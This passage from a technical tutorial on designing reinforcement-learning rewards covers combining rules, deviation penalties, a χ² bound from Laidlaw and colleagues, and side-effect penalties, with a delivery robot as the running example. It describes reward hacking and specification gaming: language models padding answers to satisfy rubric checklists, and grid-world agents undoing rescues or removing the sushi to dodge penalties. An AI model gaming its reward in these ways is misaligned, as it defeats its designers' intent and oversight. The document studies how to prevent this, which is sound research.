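| D | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

The plain sum puts both correct answers far ahead. After separate standardization, C ties with D, although C is wrong and its style score is only 0.01 higher.

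### Limiting a term instead of equalizing it

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a problem of this kind in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. In their experiments, a language model judge scores answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria. Some criteria have a larger gain, meaning a larger gap between the average score of answers that meet the criterion and those that don't. A criterion with a large gain counts for more, even when the weights are equal.

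One experiment removed the imbalance between criteria by rescaling each one so that answers that failed it averaged 0 and answers that met it averaged 1. The rescaling used the true labels, which nobody would have in practice. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly still fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because dividing by a small difference between the two averages also enlarges the errors in that criterion's scores.

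Clipping the scores worked better than equalizing them. For each group of answers, Fan and colleagues sort all the scores, split them into a low and a high cluster, and clip every score to the interval between the medians of the two clusters. They then take the ordinary mean over the criteria. This raised the two figures to 77.2% and 16.1%.

They also used the clipped scores to train Mistral-7B. This raised its mark on a writing benchmark, on a scale from 10 to 100, from 43.3 to 52.2. Training on raw scores raised it to 45.8, and training on scores passed through a sigmoid raised it to 48.5. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs. Because the runs lasted only one pass through the data and the clipping interval moves with the policy's answers, the experiment doesn't show whether the method would still work under much longer training.

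### The easy term fills first

Even on a common scale, some terms are much easier to raise than others. Liu and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered better under GDPO.

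Reducing the weight of the easy term is the natural response, but it can have little effect unless the reduction is large. With the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

Paying for length only when the answer was correct worked better. The table gives results on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

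| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a separate length reward, both methods left the model less accurate on these problems than before training, but slightly more accurate on four other sets of mathematics problems. On the AIME, only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the starting model, but it also led to more long answers. Changing the length reward's weight also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

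The designer could reward the robot for low battery use only on trips that end with an intact parcel. Otherwise, the robot could score well on the battery term without delivering anything, because it uses almost no power while parked.

### Mean, product and worst term

Making one term conditional on another can stop the first from compensating for the second. Changing the rule that combines the terms is a more general solution. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for punctuality, 0.9 for battery use and 0.1 for the condition of the parcels, while another scores 0.6 on all three.

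SmoothMax, the rule that Tracey and colleagues used for the tokamak, is a weighted average of the terms:

SmoothMax = Σ wᵢxᵢ·exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ·exp(αxᵢ)

The weights wᵢ express the importance of each term. At α = 0 the formula is an ordinary weighted mean. When α is below about −5, the result nearly equals the worst term. The table uses equal weights.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Robot's best speed (m/s) |
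|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean (the nth root of the product) | 0.433 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| SmoothMax, α = −5 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Only the mean prefers the policy that wrecks the parcels.

The last column combines the robot's speed term, v/6, with its gentleness term, 1 − v²/36, both scaled to the motor's range. Under every combining rule, the best speed is at least 3 m/s, which is at least nine standard deviations above the pilot average. Capping the speed term at 1.5 m/s, as min(v/1.5, 1), makes the best speed exactly 1.5 m/s under all four rules. The cap keeps the robot slow, while the combining rule prevents one term from making up for another.

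Terms that are multiplied together don't need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by ten multiplies the whole reward by ten and leaves the best policy unchanged. They do need a meaningful zero, which standardized scores lack. A robot two standard deviations too slow and three too rough would score (−2) × (−3) = 6, while a robot that is average at both would score 0.

The choice of rule also affects what a policy learns in training. Under the mean, an extra 0.1 on any term adds the same amount, so the policy improves whichever terms are easiest and may neglect the hard one. Under a product, a parked robot with a speed score of zero gets no reward for better battery use or gentler handling. It can still gain by starting to move, but if a second term is also zero, improving any single term leaves the reward at zero.

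A rule that follows the worst term hides progress on the others, as happened when the tokamak policies had to place a second X-point. SmoothMax can even penalize that progress, because raising a term also lowers its weight in the average. At α = −5, raising a term reduces the combined reward once the term is more than 0.2 above it. If the parcel score is stuck at 0.1, a policy that scores 0.9 on the other two terms gets a combined reward of 0.128, and letting both fall to 0.39 increases it to 0.193.

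This does little harm while the terms stay close together, but a policy that can't improve its hardest term has a reason to get worse at everything else. Another soft version of the minimum avoids the problem:

−(1/5)·ln(mean of exp(−5xᵢ))

It always rises when any term rises, and it still prefers the balanced policy, by 0.60 to 0.31.

### Why summed log-sigmoids act like AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a combining rule from a definition of success. They count an answer as good on a property, such as helpfulness, if people would prefer it to a reference answer. As with the sigmoid reward described earlier, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these sigmoids.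 The logarithm of that product is a sum:

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref)

Adding log-sigmoids therefore acts like a logical AND. The logarithm suits RLHF because, with a divergence penalty of strength 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(u), up to a constant. When u is the sum of the log-sigmoids, exp(u) is the probability that the answer is good on every property.

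Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both answers have the same total raw score, so training on the plain sum favours neither. Training on the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8.

The transform also flattens high scores. If one answer has a 99.9% chance of being good and another has a 99% chance, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the second by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. Below the reference, the curve approaches a straight line with a slope of 1, so a very bad term still provides a training signal, which it would not in a product of raw terms.

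Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum gave more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in RLHF and when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 answers. It already had an advantage when the policy had moved only slightly from the starting model and reward hacking was rare. They attribute this early advantage to the AND effect. The gap widened as the policy moved further from the starting model.

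The reference values act as weights, because a term with a low reference flattens early, after which improving the other terms raises the total more. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone, a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, so they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores instead. A designer of a hand-written reward could take reference values from the pilot record. σ(v − 1.2) would not be interpretable as a probability, and the designer would have to choose the steepness of each sigmoid by hand, but the sum would still discourage lopsided behaviour.

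The independence assumption can also fail. If a confident tone inflates both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the two errors occur together, and the AND gives little protection.

### Checklists that a policy can fill cheaply

The problem with additive rewards is easy to see in rubric training, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early paper on training language models with rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the weighted sum on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, using two measures. Coverage scores answers on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A different language model judged both.

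| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Under the weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much reward as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital, and it is much easier to write. The paper tested for this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

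The grouped version rewards a set of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, the marginal reward for one is the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability that the answer meets all the others. For example, if the answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of three criteria, improving on a fourth adds one eighth of the reward it would add if the other three were certain to be met. In the editing test, naming an item in passing gained nothing under the grouped version. The failure clauses cancel a group's reward under stated conditions, such as when the answer gives advice that delays urgent care.

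None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The reward still sums the group scores, so extra material still raises it, and answers under the best grouped reward were more than three times as long as before training. Strict AND wasn't essential, since partial credit within each group reached 36.3 and asking the judge for one overall score reached 36.7. All these variants stop rewarding each criterion separately, and that seems to matter more than the exact rule.

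*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Meeting extra criteria can no longer make up for failing an essential one. But the policy can still leave one essential criterion partly met and collect the rest of the reward.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. The model uses the pattern of met and unmet criteria to estimate an answer's overall quality, so two answers with the same number of points can receive different rewards. With Qwen3.5-4B, this method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average across four sets of tasks. It assumes that every criterion indicates the same underlying quality, but a robot's speed and gentleness are separate qualities.

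All-or-nothing rewards also produce many ties. With a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers in the medical experiment had identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. A criterion that every answer meets gives no signal either. *RuACT* (2026) splits such a criterion into up to three finer ones that some of the current answers meet and others don't, and divides the original weight among them. This restores the signal, but it also restarts optimization on a requirement that the answers had already met. If the delivery robot only needs to drive no faster than 1.5 m/s, runs that all meet this limit should tie on that term.

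## Penalizing departure from typical states

Caps, target ranges and combining rules change how the terms of a reward pay. A deviation penalty leaves those terms alone and subtracts a cost that grows as the policy departs from a baseline:

R′ = R − λ·d

where d is the distance from the baseline and λ is the cost of one unit of distance. For the delivery robot, d could be the squared number of standard deviations from the pilot average:

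R′(v) = 3v − 0.2v² − λ((v − 1.2)/0.2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

v = 1.2 + 2.52/(0.4 + 50λ)

The 2.52 is the robot's marginal reward at 1.2 m/s. The true reward in the table again assumes that parcel damage grows with the fourth power of speed.

| λ | Best speed (m/s) | True reward there | Best speed if a smoother floor halves the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.4 | 1.25 |
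| 0.1 | 1.67 | 3.9 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | −23.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.001 | 6 | −162 | 6 |

The penalty is nearly flat close to 1.2 m/s, so the robot always settles somewhat above the pilot average. A weight of 0.1 brings it close to its best true speed of 1.75 m/s, but a designer who doesn't know the damage curve could only find that weight by luck. With a weight ten times smaller, the robot wrecks the parcels.

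A penalty on the plain distance, λ|v − 1.2|/0.2, behaves more like a hard cap. It holds the robot at exactly 1.2 m/s for any λ above 0.504, but at λ = 0.4 the best speed is 2.5 m/s. Unlike the Gaussian range term, both penalties help a policy that has not yet learned to drive. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.1, for example, the marginal reward at standstill is 9.

The pilot average is only one possible baseline. A designer can also compare the policy's behaviour with everything a base policy does, which keeps the agent in familiar states. If the aim is instead to limit what the agent changes around it, the designer can compare its surroundings with their starting state, or with how they would look if the agent had done nothing.

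### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

Suppose the pilot robot had an average of 4 people within ten metres, with a standard deviation of 2, and slowed down in crowds, so that the correlation between speed and crowding was −0.8. Driving at 1.5 m/s among 7 people puts both features 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the pilot robot practically never combined them. It often drove at 1.5 m/s with only one person nearby, which puts speed 1.5 standard deviations above average and crowding 1.5 below. A penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared deviations is 4.5λ in both cases.

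The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of feature values, m the list of pilot averages, and S the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

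Driving fast now scores 22.5 through the crowd and 2.5 on the empty pavement. If the features follow bell curves, more than a quarter of the pilot readings score above 2.5, but only about one in 77,000 scores above 22.5.

The joint distance can heavily penalize sensor noise when two features are nearly duplicates. If their correlation is 0.999, moving each a tenth of a standard deviation in opposite directions scores 20. It also measures from a single centre. If the pilot robot spent half its time standing at customers' doors and half driving at 1.2 m/s, its average speed is 0.6 m/s, a speed it hardly ever used. The designer can keep separate statistics for handovers and driving, or train a classifier to recognize typical combinations.

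### A lower bound on the true reward

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues says how strong a deviation penalty has to be. It covers a proxy R̃ that has a correlation r with the true reward R under the base policy. Let J be a policy's average reward over its occupancy measure μ, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. For any policy π that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

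[J(π, R) − J(base, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) }

The left side is the gain in true reward, which the designer can't measure. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π/μ_base − 1 ]

The divergence is zero if the two policies visit every state and action equally often. It becomes very large if π spends much of its time on something the base policy rarely does.

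The proof starts by standardizing both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A policy can raise that mean only by visiting some states more often than the base policy does, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to the remainder's standard deviation times √χ².

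Dropping the constants leaves an objective that training can use:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 calls for a weight of 0.87 standard deviations of the proxy, 0.9 calls for 0.44, and 0.99 calls for 0.14.

The robot's five pilot speeds allow a small check of the theorem. A policy that always drives at 1.5 m/s has χ² = 5 − 1 = 4, because that speed made up a fifth of the pilot readings. The proxy rises by 1.48 standard deviations and r is 0.994, so the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 1.27 standard deviations. The actual gain is 1.33. The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that drives at 6 m/s, because the robot never drove at that speed in the pilot and the ratio is therefore infinite.

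RLHF normally uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of μ_π/μ_base. A logarithm grows slowly, so the penalty can be too small to deter behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. Suppose one pilot reading in a million was at 6 m/s, and the robot can choose a new speed every second. With a χ² weight of 0.055, which the formula gives for the five usual speeds, the best policy spends about one second an hour at 6 m/s. Halving the weight raises this to about two seconds. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy spends six seconds an hour there, and halving the weight raises this to 40 minutes.

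The χ² divergence also penalizes the rare extremes that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous. The two earlier policies with KL divergences of 0.02 and 0.0003 nats have χ² divergences of about a million and a hundred million, respectively.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Nobody can list how often a real policy visits every state, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a neural network called a discriminator. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, repeats five steps:

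1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of records apart. The output of a perfect discriminator, D, is the logarithm of μ_π/μ_base.
3. Average exp(D) − 1 over the current policy's records to estimate χ².
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)·exp(D) from the reward of each step the current policy took.
5. Update the policy with PPO, using these adjusted rewards.

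The exponential can become very large when the discriminator is highly confident, so the researchers clip the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². In their more realistic control tasks, they also start training from the base policy. In a check on one of these tasks, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log ratio.

### Similar actions, different states

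RLHF compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same state, which is much easier than comparing their occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons amount to the same thing. But over a longer task, small differences in action can add up to a large difference in the states a policy reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes almost the same action at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

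They also prove that penalizing action differences can't give a guarantee like the one above, whichever standard divergence the designer uses and however it is scaled. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and one action leads permanently from the good state to the bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy takes that action 1% of the time and the rival policy takes it 2% of the time. The two policies differ by only 0.004 nats of KL divergence in the good state, but the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half under the base policy to two thirds under the rival. As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference in actions approaches zero while the difference in states stays about as large.

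The experiments cover the glucose simulator, the highway merge, and a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
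| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing the states visited as well as the actions, and switching from KL to χ² added little. Penalizing action differences worked well in the traffic task, so its theoretical weakness does not always matter.

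The choice of divergence mattered more for a small language model, scored with a larger and more robust reward model. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL and χ² penalties raised it to 16.81 and 16.94. When another language model compared each run's answers with the base policy's, the worst of the five KL runs won 11.9% of the comparisons and the worst χ² run won 52.0%.

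### What the bound leaves open

The theorem can rule out reward hacking, but it doesn't always guarantee an improvement. For every correlation r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which the right side of the bound is never positive, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards. A weak correlation also limits the improvement that the bound can guarantee. The guaranteed improvement is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, a factor that equals 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.15 when r is 0.3.

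The bound also doesn't guarantee a policy close to the best one unless the base policy is already close. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty on states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed 11%. The base policy in the pandemic task imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and staying near them ruled out most of the possible gain.

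The results in the table also use the best weight for each method, and finding it required the true reward. Of the seven weights tried for the χ² penalty on states and actions in the glucose task, only three beat the base policy. The largest weight was one standard deviation of the proxy, the most the theorem ever calls for, yet it produced −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. An exact optimizer with an exact estimate of χ² could not have done worse than the base policy at that weight, so the discriminator or the training presumably went wrong. A designer without access to the true reward should have people score some of the trained policy's runs before trusting the guarantee.

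### A dog's gait in place of thirteen penalties

A reward for forward speed alone often teaches a simulated legged robot to flail its limbs, so engineers add penalties for problems such as jerky movements, high torque and hard impacts. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced 13 such terms with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd.

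They first converted the recording to the proportions of a four-legged robot. A discriminator then learned to output 1 for pairs of successive states from the dog and −1 for pairs from the policy. The policy's style reward was

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output, so motion that passes for the dog's earns 1 and obviously different motion earns nothing. Training maximized 0.65 times this reward plus 0.35 times a reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate.

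They compared this with the 13 terms and with no style reward. The cost of transport is the robot's power use divided by the product of its weight and speed.

| Style reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 | Cost of transport at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
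| Motion prior | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

Without a style reward, the robot followed its speed commands very accurately by vibrating its feet against the ground, but this motion was too violent to try on real hardware. The motion prior gave the most efficient gait and worked on the real robot, although the robot moved 4–10% slower than commanded. The policy also followed speed and turning commands that the recording did not contain, and it changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s.

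Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the dog's gait, which evolved over millions of years. A delivery robot's pilot logs would not bring that benefit, but with them the designer would not have to think of every odd movement in advance. *PALo* (2025), which describes a later controller for four-legged robots, points out that a complicated hand-written reward can have loopholes too.

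The style reward can't fall below zero, which limits the penalty for strange motion. This did no harm here, because the reward for following commands also has a ceiling. But the delivery robot's speed term has no ceiling, and the robot gets 7.5 more reward per second at 6 m/s than at 1.2 m/s. If the largest possible style penalty is 4, it still gets more total reward by driving at 6 m/s.

### Penalizing changes to the surroundings

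A robot driving at a typical speed can still knock over a vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study penalties for changes like this, which a designer can't list one by one. Their penalty has the usual form, with a weight small enough that the agent still makes the changes its task requires. The agent should break eggs to make an omelette, but walk around the vase when it only has to cross the room.

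They built a small grid world to test for each of several bad incentives. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty once the customer eats the sushi, because the sushi can't be restored. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. A delivery robot with this baseline might put back every crate that the warehouse staff had moved.

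Comparing the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing all along removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

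The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But some actions, such as placing a vase on the belt, cause damage later, so computing the penalty requires simulating the futures with and without the action and comparing them over time.

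The distance measure matters too. The simplest one asks how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without paying extra. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

d = average over states s of max(0, reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s))

Here reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if the designer discounts for the number of steps. In a grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so the agent pushes it sideways even though that route is slightly longer.

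Even this measure can penalize repeated damage less and less. With 100 vases there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of broken and intact ones, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. Under the undiscounted formula, the penalty is 0.5 for the first broken vase, 0.25 for the second, and less than 0.001 for the tenth.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents it, the penalty measures how much an action a changes the agent's ability to pursue those goals, compared with a baseline action a₀ such as doing nothing:

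penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still earn for auxiliary goal i, and all the auxiliary rewards are positive. Suppose the delivery robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 by going to three other places. Turning a corner might change these to 9.9, 8.1 and 6, for a penalty of 0.008λ. Driving into a ditch would make all of them 0, for a penalty of λ. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring abilities its task doesn't need.

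*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) justifies this by treating reward design as a repeated game in which the designer will discover mistakes and correct them. An agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably pursue the corrected one. The auxiliary goals need not resemble the true goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce careful but effective behaviour in grid worlds, and that variants of the method compared favourably with one that preserves reachability.

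Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise baseline, avoided all the bad incentives they tested for. The return-to-baseline measure failed in the box world with every baseline. The test worlds are tiny enough for a program to list every state, and the paper presents them as a proof of concept.

Side-effect penalties would not slow the delivery robot down, because a robot that drives at 6 m/s without crashing can afterwards reach everything it could reach before. They should be used alongside a cap or a penalty on unusual speeds, and can't replace either.

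### Fixing the weight, or fixing the limit

With a fixed penalty weight, the robot's speed depends on the rest of the reward. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.16, the best speed is 1.5 m/s, the top of the intended range. If the designer doubles the speed term from 3v to 6v, the best speed rises to 1.86 m/s.

The designer can fix the permitted deviation instead and let training find the weight. After each batch of runs, the training program updates

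λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average d − limit))

where η is a small step size. The weight, now called a multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. For the robot, 1.5 m/s corresponds to d = 2.25. With that limit the multiplier settles at 0.16 for the original reward, at 0.18 on the smoother floor, and at 0.36 after the designer doubles the speed term. The best speed stays at 1.5 m/s throughout.

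Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only replace the difficulty of specifying a reward with that of specifying the constraints. That is a fair objection to constraints on vague qualities such as smoothness, but a speed limit for pavements is easier to specify than the relative weights of speed and shocks.

The constraint applies to the average of d, so a policy can offset large deviations with time spent near the typical speed. When d is the full squared distance, brief sprints raise the average far too much. But if the training code clips d at 10, the robot can spend 22.5% of its time at 6 m/s and the rest at 1.2 m/s and keep the average at 2.25. This earns a reward of 5.0 per second, compared with 4.05 for driving steadily at 1.5 m/s.

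*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight of an attainable-utility penalty during operation. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical procedures that tune a threshold according to observed errors, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to recognize these outcomes when they happen, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad any one of them is.

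A third option is to end the episode when a feature crosses a limit, as Subbotin and colleagues did with their tokamak controller. Their discount factor was 0.9 per step, so the agent could lose at most ten steps' worth of full reward when an episode ended early. They also suggest that, after training, a power plant could treat anything outside the normal operating space as a failure and activate its protection systems.

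The average the policy settles on then depends on how precisely it can control the feature. Suppose the robot's shift ends if any of its once-a-second speed readings exceeds 2 m/s. If the readings vary independently around the average with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the best average over a one-hour shift is about 1.18 m/s, because going faster makes an early end too likely. If a better motor controller reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 m/s, the best average rises to about 1.78 m/s.

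### Standing still

Many penalties in robotics apply to effort, acceleration or jerk. They implicitly treat rest as the baseline, so a robot can avoid them completely by not moving. A penalty on deviation from the average speed of 1.2 m/s does apply to a parked robot, which is six standard deviations below average and loses 36λ per second.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, measured how much such penalties interfere with learning. They wrote the reward as

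r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour

and trained simulated robot arms on four manipulation tasks with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt actions. With w = 0.25, arms trained on the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time. When training began with the task reward alone and added the penalties only after progress had levelled off, success rose to 97.6% at the same final weight. In a mobile-robot simulation, the same change raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%.

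The method stores the task and behaviour rewards separately for each step, so training can reuse old experience after the weight changes. The results average only three runs per setting, and success in the manipulation tasks fell at higher weights even with the two stages. The method helps when standing still is only a local optimum, meaning that a policy that had learned to move well would earn more. If the penalties are so large that standing still earns more than the best possible performance, the designer has to reduce them.

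### Ending the episode to stop the losses

A large deviation penalty can make the total reward negative, which again gives the robot stuck in mud a reason to tip itself over. With λ = 1, the robot loses 24.4 reward per second, or about 14,600 over ten minutes.

The designer can make the penalty for ending early larger than the total penalties the agent could incur in the rest of the episode, though it may have to be very large. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison subtracts only 0.5 when an episode terminates, less than the 1 it subtracts for a collision. A penalty that small works only if rewards outweigh penalties over the remaining steps.

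Adding a constant, say 25 per second, keeps the robot's reward positive in the mud and is harmless if the shift has a fixed length. But if the episode ends when the robot reaches the customer's door, the constant gives the robot an incentive to arrive later.

### Free violations below a floor

Training code for legged robots sometimes replaces any negative total reward with zero, which removes the incentive to end the episode. But once the total for a step is at zero, further violations in that step don't lower the reward any more.

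Suppose dropping a parcel from a height carries a penalty of 500 and saves a minute of careful unloading, during which the robot could earn 200 by driving. Without a floor, the robot loses 300 overall by dropping the parcel. With a floor at zero, it loses at most the few points it would have earned in the second of the drop, so it gains nearly 200 overall.

Multiplying the positive terms by exp(−penalty) is smoother but fails in the same way, since the penalty can't take away more than a step's own positive reward. It is safer to apply the floor only to mild penalties, such as those for jerky motion, and to subtract serious ones afterwards. The designer then needs a penalty for early termination again, but it only has to be large enough to offset the serious penalties.

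### Keeping the base policy's faults

If the pilot robot regularly cut across a flower bed, a discriminator trained on its logs will classify that route as normal. The obvious fix is to remove those runs from the logs, but this works only if someone noticed that the robot was crossing the flower bed.

A deviation penalty preserves some of the base policy's faults more than others. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in a small world where a robot waters tomatoes and the base policy acted at random 10% of the time. Training with the χ² penalty on states and actions raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, at least partly because the policy could drop the random mistakes, which earned nothing. The faults that survive are those that raise the proxy reward, and training can make them more frequent. The pilot robot drove at 1.5 m/s in a fifth of its readings. With the weight from the theorem,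 driving at that speed all the time incurs a penalty of 0.11 per second and gains 0.75 in proxy reward, so training turns an occasional speed into the usual one. That was an improvement for the parcels, but a habit of cutting across flower beds would spread in the same way if it saved time.

A designer who wants better behaviour than the base policy's can move the baseline in stages. People review the trained policy, and if they approve of it, its runs become the new record. The review is essential because a baseline that followed the policy automatically would drift with it, as running statistics do.

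## Testing a remedy under rising optimization pressure

The delivery robot's reward depends on a single variable, so the designer can calculate its best speed by hand. With ten features and a neural network, the designer has to train policies and observe their behavior. A single training run shows only what one network learned in a given amount of time, so a useful test repeats the training with increasing optimization pressure.

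### The procedure

1. Train at four or more levels of pressure, for instance by making the network ten times larger at each level or training it for longer. Use several random seeds at each level.
2. Log each raw feature beside its transformed value. A capped speed term reads 4.5 per second at 1.5 m/s and at 6 m/s, so only the raw speed tells the two apart.
3. Count the share of time the policy spends beyond each cap, near each edge of a range, and at physical limits such as the motor's 6 m/s. The pilot runs give the normal share. Only 5% of the pilot speeds were above 1.5 m/s.
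4. Score a sample of runs on a measure that training never uses, such as the condition of parcels opened after delivery.
5. Halve and double each cap, range and weight, and retrain.

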